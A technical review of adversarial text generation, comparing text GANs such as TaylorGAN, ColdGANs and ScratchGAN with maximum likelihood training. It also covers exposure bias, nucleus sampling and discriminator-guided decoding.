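Two later comparisons on news text did not reproduce ScratchGAN's lead over maximum likelihood. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *TaylorGAN*, reran the published program and measured a Fréchet distance of 0.0194 for both methods. With a batch of 64 instead of 512, ScratchGAN's distance doubled to 0.0390, which supports the original finding about batch size. Kim, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation*, measured 0.021 for both methods on news, but ScratchGAN was slightly worse on two collections of short sentences. Their human raters gave both methods the same average score for news sentences, 3.157 out of 5. On these measures, ScratchGAN therefore roughly equalled a maximum likelihood model of its time, but it needed much larger batches and covered real text less well.

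### Getting more from each sample

REINFORCE uses only the discriminator's score for the sentence that the generator wrote. But the discriminator is a neural network that turns words into vectors, so a program can also compute how its score would change if one of those vectors moved slightly. TaylorGAN uses this to estimate the scores of sentences that the generator did not write. If a sentence x has the word w at some position, the estimated reward for putting v there instead is

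$$\tilde R(v)=R(x)+(e_v-e_w)\cdot\nabla_{e_w}R(x)$$

Here e_v and e_w are the vectors of the two words. One sample then provides an estimate for every word in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is reliable only for words with similar vectors, so TaylorGAN gives more weight to close neighbours. A setting called the bandwidth controls how far this weight spreads. With a bandwidth of zero, the method reduces to REINFORCE, which is correct on average but noisy. With an infinite bandwidth, it treats all words as neighbours, which makes the gradient steadier but systematically wrong.

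With batches of only 64, the intermediate setting had a Fréchet distance of 0.0149 on news, compared with 0.0181 for the REINFORCE setting and 0.0449 for the infinite one. Maximum likelihood scored 0.0194, slightly worse than the REINFORCE setting. ScratchGAN scored 0.0390 with the same batch size, so much of TaylorGAN's improvement over it must have come from the rest of the system. Maximum likelihood remained well ahead on the language-model score, with 3.43 against TaylorGAN's 4.02 (lower is better).

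Kim and colleagues' ConcreteGAN reduces the search instead. One adversarial game trains a generator to produce vectors like those an autoencoder makes from real sentences. A second game uses REINFORCE to train the decoder that turns the vectors into words. The decoder therefore starts each sentence from a vector that resembles a real sentence's vector. ConcreteGAN had a slightly lower Fréchet distance than maximum likelihood on all three datasets (0.019 against 0.021 on news) and a higher human rating (3.34 against 3.16). However, the researchers did not vary the temperature, so a maximum likelihood model at a lower temperature might have done as well. ConcreteGAN's autoencoder also still trains on the likelihood of real sentences in every round.

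Kumar and Tsvetkov (2020), in the workshop paper *End-to-End Differentiable GANs for Text Generation*, removed the sampling step. They represented each word by a pretrained vector and had the generator pass a sequence of these vectors directly to the discriminator, so the gradient could flow back as it does for images. Without any other pretraining, this method was more stable than other text GANs and outperformed them, but it still did worse than maximum likelihood. The noise of REINFORCE therefore cannot fully explain why text GANs fell behind. Kumar and Tsvetkov suspected that the causes included word-by-word generation, the network designs it requires, and a basic difference in what the Wasserstein distance means for images and for text.

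### Why the generator keeps too little

An exact gradient would not stop the generator's output from narrowing. For a fixed discriminator, SeqGAN's average reward is the average of the discriminator's scores, weighted by the generator's probabilities. It is therefore highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring text, as Goodfellow had pointed out for images. Suppose three sentences score 0.60, 0.59 and 0.20. Splitting the output evenly between the first two gives an average reward of 0.595, while writing only the first gives 0.60. The generator therefore maximizes its reward by never writing the second sentence, even though it scores almost as well as the first.

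Maximum likelihood always presses the model to restore a missing real sentence, because the penalty for leaving it out has no upper limit. The difference is easy to see in a generator that has one logit for each complete text. The two methods push the logit of text x by

$$\underbrace{Q(x)\,\big(D(x)-J\big)}_{\text{average reward}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{P(x)-Q(x)}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

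where P(x) is the text's frequency in the real data. In the earlier three-text example, B makes up half of real text, but the narrow model writes it only 1% of the time. An ideal discriminator scores B at 0.98, far above the average reward of 0.34. Even so, the push towards B is only 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.006, because the generator so rarely writes it. Likelihood training pushes with a force of 0.49, about 77 times as much. Since REINFORCE estimates its push by sampling, 99 samples in 100 contain no B at all.

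In the basic game, only further training of the discriminator counteracts collapse, by lowering A's score and raising B's. The generator can benefit from this only if it still produces B occasionally, or produces something similar enough for the network to generalise. Once B has become very rare, the generator may never receive the correction.

A direct remedy is to pay the generator for variety. If β times the entropy of Q is added to the average reward, the best response to a fixed discriminator becomes

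$$Q(x)\propto e^{D(x)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the three sentences above would get probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, so the generator would still produce the second one. TaylorGAN includes a bonus of this kind, computed for each next-word distribution. When Lin, Wu and colleagues tested the system without it, perplexity on real news rose from 72 to 310, a sign that the generator had stopped covering much of the real text. The Fréchet distance rose only from 0.0149 to 0.0200, close to the maximum likelihood model's 0.0194, so a researcher who looked only at that distance could have missed most of the loss.

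### Narrowing without a useful reward

Noise alone can also narrow a generator's output. If two words are again equally likely but both earn a reward of 1, each update makes whichever word the generator draws more likely, so the generator will probably draw it again. Neither word gains on average over many runs, but in each run one tends to pull ahead by chance.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) showed this effect with realistic distributions. They took 10,000 next-word distributions over 30,715 tokens from a trained translation model and applied a single REINFORCE step with a constant reward of 1. The expected change is zero, yet most updates increased the probability of the top ten tokens, and average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

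They then gave the "right" token a reward of 2, the ten tokens the model initially rated most likely a reward of 1, and all others 0. They used about 1,000 times the usual learning rate and repeated the experiment 100 times. The right token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, which they estimated to be about the length of a real training run. In the real translation model, the right token was already in first place about two-thirds of the time. In about half of the remaining cases it was fourth or lower, where training had practically no chance of moving it to first.

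Choshen and colleagues also trained a complete German–English system. With BLEU as the reward, its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, while the average entropy of its predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When they replaced BLEU with a constant reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72, so nearly all of the gain came without any information about which translations were good. They suspected that the gain came from the sharper distribution, and offered this as an explanation for Caccia and colleagues' finding that lowering the temperature can match the gains of adversarial training.

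Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, agreed that policy gradients sharpen the distribution but disputed the conclusion about rewards. They pointed out that Choshen's system had little left to learn, because it trained on the same kind of data before and during reinforcement learning. In a similar setting of their own, no method gained much more than 0.5 BLEU. They therefore also took a model trained on one collection of translations and adapted it to another, using only BLEU scores as feedback:

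| Training on the new collection | BLEU | Rise in the top token's average probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| Five samples per sentence, compared with each other | 27.08 | 104% |
| Maximum likelihood on the correct translations | 29.38 | 25% |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution most and improved nothing, so sharpening cannot explain the gains in this setting. Adding the baseline raised the score by almost 2 BLEU, probably because training could then make bad translations less likely as well as good ones more likely. Comparing several samples for the same input, as some modern policy-gradient methods also do, helped even more. The model in the last row had an unfair advantage because it was trained on the correct translations, while the others were trained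 only on scores. But a text GAN has the same advantage, because it has a corpus of real sentences to learn from. Likelihood training on such sentences worked better than training on scores with any of the reward methods, and it sharpened the distribution least.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A policy gradient can teach a model when the reward is informative and the model already produces some good outputs. Kiegeland and Kreutzer say that all their methods would fail from a random start because random translations would earn no reward. ScratchGAN avoided this problem by rewarding every word, using a discriminator that started untrained, like the generator.

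### The adversarial generator in ELECTRA

Most comparisons between adversarial and likelihood training changed several things at once. An appendix to *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) contains a cleaner one. ELECTRA is a method for training a network to understand text. A small generator fills in about 15% of the words in a passage, and a discriminator classifies every word as original or replaced. If the generator fills in the original word, it counts as original. After training, only the discriminator is used for tasks such as question answering.

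In the standard version, the generator is trained by maximum likelihood to predict the missing words. Clark and colleagues also tried training it with REINFORCE to make the discriminator fail. Their setup made this easier in several ways. The generator is given the real words on both sides of every gap and fills all the gaps at once, so errors cannot build up from one word to the next. The researchers assumed that the discriminator's prediction for each replaced word does not depend on the other replacements, which gives each word a separate reward. They also trained a network to predict the reward and used its prediction as a baseline.

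The adversarial generator still did worse, predicting 58% of the missing words correctly, compared with 65% for a generator of the same size trained by maximum likelihood. It also put most of its probability on a single word at each gap, so its replacements had little variety. Both faults of text GANs thus appeared in a setting with no long sentences and no exposure bias. Clark and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy mainly to the large number of samples reinforcement learning needs when there are so many words to choose from.

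The likelihood-trained generator had an advantage in predicting missing words because it was trained on the right answers, and the adversarial generator's 58% accuracy is rather impressive without them. But the generator's main purpose was to help train the discriminator, and the adversarial version was worse at that too. Discriminators trained with it scored lower on language-understanding tasks than those trained with the likelihood version, though they still beat BERT.

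### ColdGANs

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) deliberately narrowed the generator's sampling to keep it close to its most likely outputs. They argued that ordinary sampling strays too far from these outputs. According to earlier work they cite, a model sampling at temperature 1 is almost certain to pick at least one very unlikely word within 20 steps. A discriminator trained on such samples may learn to recognise those mistakes and little else.

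An experiment with news summaries supported this. The researchers trained a discriminator to distinguish human summaries from ones sampled at temperature 1. On average, it gave human summaries a 0.79 probability of being human and new samples at temperature 1 a probability of 0.23. But it gave 0.76 to summaries generated at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. It could hardly distinguish these from human writing, although they are close to what a summarisation system would output. A discriminator trained with temperature 0 summaries instead had the reverse problem, giving samples at temperature 1 a probability of 0.84.

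The generator and the discriminator therefore need to train on the same kind of samples. Simply lowering the temperature does not work, because the generator can adjust its logits to compensate. ColdGANs use importance sampling instead. The program draws text x from a colder distribution Q̂ and multiplies its update by Q(x)/Q̂(x), which leaves the average gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat Q}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{\hat Q(x)}\,D(x)\,\nabla\log Q(x)\right]$$

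For example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities of three words from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Their weights are 0.77, 1.5 and 4.6, so the rare word appears less often but counts for more when it does. The weights multiply along a sentence and can become very large, so the researchers capped them at 5 and added a correction term. In practice, a limited number of low-temperature samples will contain few unlikely words, so the generator learns mostly from text close to what it already rates as most probable.

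The best version mixes low-temperature samples with nucleus sampling, which at each step samples only from the most likely words that together hold most of the probability. The reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies the text as human-written and 0 otherwise. Earlier versions of the generator supply 1% of the discriminator's training examples, to keep the two networks from cycling without progress.

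All the models started from maximum likelihood training. The experiments used two pretrained text-to-text networks, T5-small (60 million parameters) and BART (400 million), to write questions about a passage and summarise news. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a human-written text.

| Model and training | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
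| T5-small, ordinary text GAN | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| T5-small, ColdGAN | 20.55 | 40.61 |
| BART, maximum likelihood | 22.68 | 40.90 |
| BART, ColdGAN | 23.05 | 41.12 |

Ordinary GAN training made the starting model worse, while ColdGAN training slightly improved it. BLEU-4 had a standard deviation below 0.09 over ten runs on T5-small, so the gain on questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on summaries were smaller, and BART's ROUGE-L score beat the previous record by only 0.01. On the third task, writing news sentences without any input, the ColdGAN had a better balance of BLEU and Self-BLEU than maximum likelihood at every temperature. Scialom and colleagues believed this was the first time a text GAN had done so. But de Masson d'Autume's 5-gram model had matched real news on these same two scores despite its very poor samples, and Scialom's team did not report a Fréchet distance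 or language-model scores for this task.

Writing questions and summaries also suits a method that stays near the most likely output. Each passage needs only one good question, the variety comes from the passages, and BART generated its final text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable output. Losing much of its range therefore does a generator little harm on these tasks.

Three professional English speakers rated BART's questions and human-written ones on a scale of 1 to 5. The ColdGAN's questions averaged 4.36 for fluency, above the maximum likelihood model's (3.80) and the human-written ones (3.66). They scored slightly lower than the others on whether the passage answered the question, with 4.01 compared to 4.11 for maximum likelihood and 4.22 for the human questions.

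## Why maximum likelihood was enough (2019–2022)

By 2020 the best text GANs roughly matched maximum likelihood training but needed much more computation. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) offered a mathematical explanation. If a discriminator can separate a model's text from real text, the model has an error that likelihood training could also correct, usually with less computation.

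### Advantage as a gradient

The discriminator f in their account judges origin and gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A high score means "generated", so the scale runs the opposite way to Goodfellow's D. The discriminator's advantage is its average score on generated text minus its average score on real text:

$$\alpha(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]$$

A discriminator that always outputs ½ has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. When half of the texts are real, a discriminator with advantage α has an accuracy of ½ + ½α. The best discriminator labels a text x "generated" whenever Q(x) exceeds P(x). In the earlier three-text example, it is right 60% of the time against the broad model and 74% against the narrow one, so the broad model, which has the higher likelihood, is also harder to detect.

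Now take a model with a fixed list of features, each between 0 and 1, and one weight θ per feature:

$$Q(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x)\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x')\Big)$$

This is a softmax over whole texts. Forward KL, which maximum likelihood minimises, equals log Z − Σθᵢ E_P[fᵢ] plus a constant. The derivative of log Z with respect to θᵢ is the model's own average of feature i, so

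$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f_i(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[f_i(x)]=\alpha(f_i)$$

Each component of the gradient is the advantage of one feature used as a discriminator. At the minimum, every component is zero, so no feature or weighted sum of features can separate the model's text from real text. Forward KL is also convex in the weights, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck, and a model that no feature can distinguish from the data must be the maximum likelihood model. A GAN that used these features as its discriminators would reach the same model if it converged. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation was already well known, but they added its interpretation as a fact about GANs.

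### Correcting the frequency of "the"

The simplest case is a unigram model, which draws each word independently of the others. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of real words but only 4% of the model's. A discriminator can detect this gap of 0.02 by comparing samples. With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step raises the word's weight by 0.02 and its frequency to 4.08%. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and it takes about a hundred of them to bring the frequency within a hundredth of a percentage point of 6%. Maximum likelihood gives 6% in a single pass, by counting the words in the corpus.

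The figure of a hundred steps also assumes that the advantage is known exactly. A discriminator that learns from samples would need about 38,000 generated words to measure a frequency of 4% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. REINFORCE also has to sample words to estimate its gradient. Likelihood training needs no generated words, because the softmax already gives the model's exact probability for "the", as it does in a neural network at every position in a real sentence.

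### Where the two goals part

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also give an example in which the model with the highest likelihood is not the hardest to distinguish from real data. Suppose someone models the ages of all living people as uniform between 0 and some maximum m. The maximum likelihood estimate of m is 119, the age of the oldest person at the time, because any lower value would give that person a probability of zero. But one in six ages sampled from this model is at least 100, so the samples are easy to tell from real ages. Samples from a model with m below 100 would be harder to detect, although that model's likelihood is zero.

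They reply that the model family is too weak, since a uniform distribution cannot decline with age. They suggest a family in which the probability of age n is proportional to e^(−θn). This fits the softmax form, with age as the only feature, so the two goals agree again.

However, the agreement covers only the average age. The fitted model gets that right but may get other things wrong. If the average is 32, the model still makes about one person in 22 a centenarian. A discriminator that checked for centenarians would detect this easily, and would favour a larger θ than maximum likelihood does. The reply therefore works only if the discriminator is limited to features that the model also has.

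For other discriminators, the researchers let the model absorb whatever the discriminator has learned. If f has an advantage of at least a on the training text, the reweighted model

$$Q'(x)\propto Q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}$$

has a loss at least a²/2 lower. In the unigram example, a discriminator that scores every word 1 except "the" has an advantage of 0.02. The formula guarantees a reduction of 0.0002, and the actual reduction is 0.0004. A converse also holds: if one model has a lower loss than another, the ratio of their probabilities yields a discriminator with a positive advantage against the worse model, provided the ratio is bounded.

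In a network that ends in a softmax, this reweighting amounts to adding the discriminator as another feature with weight −a. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that one may as well train a larger network by likelihood.

### One token at a time

Reweighting whole texts is not feasible, because the new probabilities must sum to one over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 5,000 and a length of 20 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁴ of them. The researchers therefore changed the game. Their next-token discriminator g receives a real prefix and one further token, which is either the real next token or one drawn from the model. Its advantage b is the average over all positions j in a text of N tokens:

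$$b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{corpus}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q(\cdot\mid x_{<j})}\,g(x_{<j},w)-g(x_{<j},x_j)\Big]$$

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate token w by e^(−b·g) and rescales the results. The sum now covers 5,000 tokens, and each update lowers the loss on a whole text by at least Nb²/2.

Their theorem comes from repeating this step. In each round, a training procedure supplies a discriminator. If its advantage is below a chosen threshold ε, the process stops. Otherwise, the discriminator is incorporated into the model and the next round begins. The loss starts at some value L₀ and cannot fall below zero, so the process takes at most 2L₀/(Nε²) rounds. For a model that starts by rating all 5,000 tokens equally, that is about 1,700 rounds at a threshold of 0.1. By the end, the procedure can no longer distinguish the model from the corpus,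 and every update has raised the likelihood.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues later tried the update on SeqGAN in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, the NeurIPS version of their paper. They used the discriminators from SeqGAN's adversarial phase to reweight the generator's next-word predictions. The generator's loss fell by at least as much as the theory predicts, so the discriminators still held information that the generator had not learned from the policy gradient. The researchers are also more cautious in this version than in the first, saying that likelihood is not always the better objective and that high likelihood does not always go with good samples.

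### Small errors in long texts

Real networks break several of the assumptions. They learn their features during training, so the loss is not convex and training can converge to a suboptimal solution. When training converges, the gradient for the last layer is still zero, so that layer's features cannot be used to distinguish the model's predictions from real text. But the model may still have flaws that only other features would detect. SeqGAN's discriminator, for example, scores complete sentences, and an autoregressive model cannot incorporate that score by adding a single term to each prediction.

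The largest gap is in how the theorem treats the model's own output, because the next-token discriminator is given only real prefixes. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at every position, it gives 1% of the probability to words that never occur there. The best next-token discriminator has an advantage of 0.01, and the flaw adds about 0.01 to the loss per token. But 63% of the model's 100-token texts will contain at least one such word, so a discriminator that reads whole texts has an advantage of 0.63. The theorem also doesn't cover what the model writes after its first mistake, where exposure bias would degrade the text.

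Cao and Vempala (2025) closed part of this gap for recurrent networks in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Their discriminator is given the k tokens after a real prefix, which are either all real or all written by the model. They prove that if it can tell the two cases apart better than chance, a somewhat larger network can reach a lower next-token loss. So once enlarging the network lowers the loss by no more than a small set amount, no discriminator up to a given size has a significant advantage. The network's size grows polynomially with k and does not depend on document length. However, the proof assumes that training finds the best network of each size, and the bound on the network's computing time grows faster than exponentially with k.

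According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on next-token likelihood approaches the true distribution of text at a rate that does not depend on text length, provided its model family can represent that distribution. If the family cannot, the error can grow in proportion to length, even when the family contains a much better model.

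A statistical method can avoid this growth, but it requires min-max optimisation, as in the generator–discriminator game. Rohatgi and colleagues consider it computationally impractical. For softmax models with fixed features, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth. An adversary could therefore help in principle when the model is too weak for its data, but there's no guarantee that anyone could train it.

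### How much exposure bias costs

Exposure bias had been a main argument for text GANs since 2015, but few researchers had measured it. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) did so by varying the prefix given to a language model. Each prefix began with the first 20 words of a Wikipedia article, followed by either the real continuation or the model's own. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias is serious, the model should write much better after a real continuation, and the difference should grow as the continuation gets longer.

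Giving the model real prefixes instead of its own improved the scores for quality and diversity by about 1% at most, and the gap hardly changed between prefixes of 20 and 100 words. In a second test, one network stood in for real text, so the correct next-word probabilities were known. A smaller network trained on the first network's output was only 1–3% further from these probabilities after its own prefixes than after prefixes from the first network.

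Human raters also found little difference. On a scale of 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at 3.61 when the 60-word prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. Ratings for consistency with the prefix differed a little more, at 3.93 for real prefixes and 3.80 for model-written ones, but a badly written prefix is also harder to continue consistently.

Artificially damaging the prefix had a much larger effect. When He and colleagues replaced 30% of its words with random ones, the quality score fell by about 10%. Even then, the text improved as the model kept writing, and they suggest that this ability to recover stops small errors from accumulating.

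An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, applies the same test to two text GANs. ScratchGAN mostly did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, while RankGAN, which starts from maximum likelihood training, still did slightly worse after its own. Training without real prefixes can evidently remove exposure bias, although the bias was small to begin with, judging by these figures.

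The test has limits. He and colleagues point out that a unigram model would pass it perfectly because it ignores its prefix. They also do not rule out a larger effect in tasks such as translation. Raters who see 20 words at a time can't notice when a text repeats itself over several paragraphs.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, studied longer texts and reached the opposite conclusion. They had the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a second GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia, as the reference for correct predictions. At each step they measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, then added up the results. The excess error is the difference between this total and what it would have been if every prefix had been real text.

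| How the model chose its words | Excess error | Repetition of four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token every time | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Nucleus sampling (94% of the probability) | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

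The table suggests that total error grows more slowly with length than the nearly quadratic rate Arora and colleagues describe. An excess of 39% makes the total 1.39 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the quadratic worst case for 500 tokens would make it 500 times as large. Some of the excess may also come from the second model, used as the standard, because it was applied to prefixes unlike the Wikipedia text it was trained on. A lower excess also doesn't always mean better writing. Temperature 1.2 has a lower excess than temperature 1, but raising the temperature made sentences less coherent in Caccia and colleagues' samples.

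Their strongest evidence comes from comparing ways of choosing each token. When GPT-2 always took the most likely token, it wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" again and again. The same network repeated itself far less when it sampled. Exposure bias thus seems modest under ordinary sampling and worse when a program searches for the most probable text. Users could reduce the damage from such a search by changing how the program chooses tokens, without retraining the model.

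### Cutting off the tail

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traced poor output to two causes. Searching for the most probable text makes it bland and repetitive, while sampling from the full distribution lets in words from an unreliable tail of unlikely tokens. To deal with both, the paper introduced nucleus sampling, the rule that ColdGANs later used. If S is the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, the new probabilities are:

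$$Q_p(w\mid\text{prefix})=\frac{Q(w\mid\text{prefix})}{\sum_{v\in S}Q(v\mid\text{prefix})}\quad\text{for } w\in S,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The older top-k rule keeps a fixed number of tokens, which is too many after "the United States of" and too few after "I saw a". Nucleus sampling adjusts the number to the distribution, and *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) cites this difference to explain why text from nucleus sampling reads more like human writing.

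The three-text example shows why such a simple rule could replace an adversary. The broad model writes A and B 40% of the time each and nonsense 20% of the time. With p at 0.75, the nucleus contains only A and B, so the model writes each half the time, almost exactly as in real text. The same rule leaves the narrow model with only A, and raising that model's temperature would bring back B and the nonsense in equal amounts. A sampling rule can trim the excess from a model that maximum likelihood has made too broad, but it can't restore what a text GAN loses when it stops writing B.

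Real models don't separate good and bad tokens so cleanly, but Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is possible in real text. For example, if a model never overestimates the probability of a token by more than 0.001, then any token it gives a probability above 0.001 must sometimes occur in real text. However, the threshold also removes rare words that people do use.

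Some researchers thought that this treated only the symptoms. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) reports that sampling rules failed to produce good text in directed tasks, where the output must follow closely from an input. It also describes unlikelihood training, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$-\log Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\big(1-Q(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

C is a set of unwanted tokens, such as ones that would repeat earlier words, and α is the strength of the penalty. This repairs the training objective itself without needing a discriminator or generated text.

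### Scale

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* explains that the transformer, a network design that can process every position in a text at once, made it practical to train on far more text in less time. The transformer suits maximum likelihood particularly well because the real prefixes that critics had blamed for exposure bias are known in advance, so the network can learn from every position in parallel. A text GAN's generator, however, has to write its training sentences one token at a time.

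By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on next-token likelihood. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues name the GPT models and Google's PaLM as the breakthrough in text generation that researchers had once hoped GANs would bring. Huszár's case against likelihood concerned models that cannot match real text, so it is weaker for larger networks, which can represent that text more closely. The success of these systems shows that likelihood was sufficient, but not that adversarial training would have failed at the same size. The larger of the two networks in the ColdGAN experiments had 400 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

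### Why images were different

Adversarial training had succeeded with images largely because it avoids computing a likelihood. This offers little advantage for text, because an autoregressive model can compute the exact probability of any text. Language researchers had also trained and compared models for decades using perplexity, a measure of likelihood.

An image can be treated the same way, one value at a time, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that this works well for tiny images of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels. But a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has more than three million values, so a model that generates them in sequence is slow, whereas a GAN produces the whole image in one pass.

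## Cooperative discriminators and the consensus game (2018–2023)

While text GANs were falling behind maximum likelihood, some researchers kept the second network but stopped setting it against the generator. They called their methods "cooperative", a word that covers three different arrangements. In cooperative decoding, a discriminator helps a trained generator choose its words. In cooperative training, two networks work towards the same target distribution. In a common-payoff game, such as the 2023 consensus game for question answering, both players receive the same payoff.

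### Help with choosing the words

Language models of 2018 tended to repeat themselves when they wrote more than a sentence or two. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, tried to cure this without retraining the model. Their program searches for the continuation y of an opening x that maximises

$$\log Q(y\mid x)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

where Q is the language model, s_k is the score from discriminator k, and λ_k is that discriminator's weight. The program learns the weights by comparing the total score of its own continuation with that of the real one.

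The four discriminators follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. One measures how closely each word resembles the words just before it, and learns how much repetition real text contains. Another penalises a sentence that contradicts or restates an earlier one. The relevance discriminator learns to tell the true continuation of a passage from the continuation of another passage. Humans wrote both continuations, so it is not trained to tell human text from machine text. The style discriminator compares the word choice of real and generated text.

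Crowd workers compared five-sentence continuations of passages from novels and hotel reviews. They preferred the new system to the same language model with ordinary beam search by 47% to 32% on novels and 47% to 34% on reviews. They preferred it to SeqGAN by 63% to 17% on novels and 55% to 22% on reviews, although SeqGAN had to learn much longer passages here than text GANs usually did. On novels, they also preferred the system's continuations to the real ones, by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues found that the real continuations were more surprising and referred back to earlier parts of the book, which workers who read quickly may not have appreciated.

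When the researchers tested one discriminator at a time on the reviews, only the repetition discriminator improved overall quality. It beat the plain language model by 50% to 27%, a wider margin than all four discriminators achieved together. The plain model's beam search probably caused much of the repetition. A year later, Holtzman and three of the same colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which reduces repetition without a discriminator.

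### Correcting a language model with a classifier

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, gave the discriminator a more exact role. They kept a trained language model Q fixed and multiplied its probabilities by a correction:

$$P_\theta(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

A second network computes the energy E(x) from the whole text, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This network learns by classifying texts as real or generated, and the probability it gives to "real" is D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(E(x))). The correction e^(−E) therefore equals D/(1 − D). If the network is an ideal discriminator, this ratio is P(x)/Q(x), so the corrected model matches the distribution of real text exactly.

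Alvarez-Melis and colleagues later used a similar reweighting in their argument for likelihood. Both cases have the same difficulty, which is that no program can compute Z, a sum over every possible text. To generate text without computing Z, Deng and colleagues draw many texts from the language model and pick one of them with probability proportional to e^(−E).

In the three-text example, ten samples from the broad model might contain four copies of A, four of B and two of the nonsense. The ideal weights are about 1.25 for A and B and 0.005 for the nonsense, so the program picks the nonsense one time in a thousand, as often as it occurs in real text. Ten samples from the narrow model would contain no B about 90% of the time, and reweighting cannot add a text that was never sampled. The researchers acknowledge that their method works only if the language model is strong enough for its samples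 to include good text.

They tested the method on 40-token continuations of news passages. The language model alone had a perplexity of 14.9, and one twice its size reached 13.9. Using the extra parameters for a discriminator instead lowered the estimated perplexity to 12.4. This discriminator read the words on both sides of each position, which a left-to-right generator cannot do. A discriminator that read only from left to right reached 13.8, hardly better than the larger language model. This agrees with the argument that one may as well train a bigger network by likelihood, except where the discriminator can use information that the generator cannot.

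Human raters preferred the corrected model's continuation to the larger language model's for 56% of the passages. They preferred real text to the best corrected model's continuation for 55%, so the gap was small for continuations of 40 tokens. But the program had to generate 10,000 candidates, or 400,000 tokens, to produce each one.

### Learning from the search

*Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020), from the same group as ColdGANs, uses a discriminator at every step of a beam search to score the unfinished summaries and favour those that look human-written. The search cannot backtrack, so it can be left with only candidates that look machine-written.

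The same group's *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from programs that play Go. From a prefix s, the program explores the token w with the highest value of

$$V(w)+c\,Q(w\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(w)}$$

V(w) is the best discriminator score the program has found among texts that continue with w. N(w) is the number of times it has tried w, N is the total number of tries from this prefix, and c is a constant. The formula favours tokens that have led to human-looking text and likely tokens that the program has rarely tried. After a fixed number of tries, the program adds the token it tried most often to the prefix and searches again from the new prefix.

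In one example, the program had to write a question whose answer was "Super Bowl". After 16 steps it had a long question that began with "What was the name of the game". It then abandoned that question and started again with "How", producing "How is called the American football game that determines the NFL champion?" The paper treats the second question as better, although it is ungrammatical.

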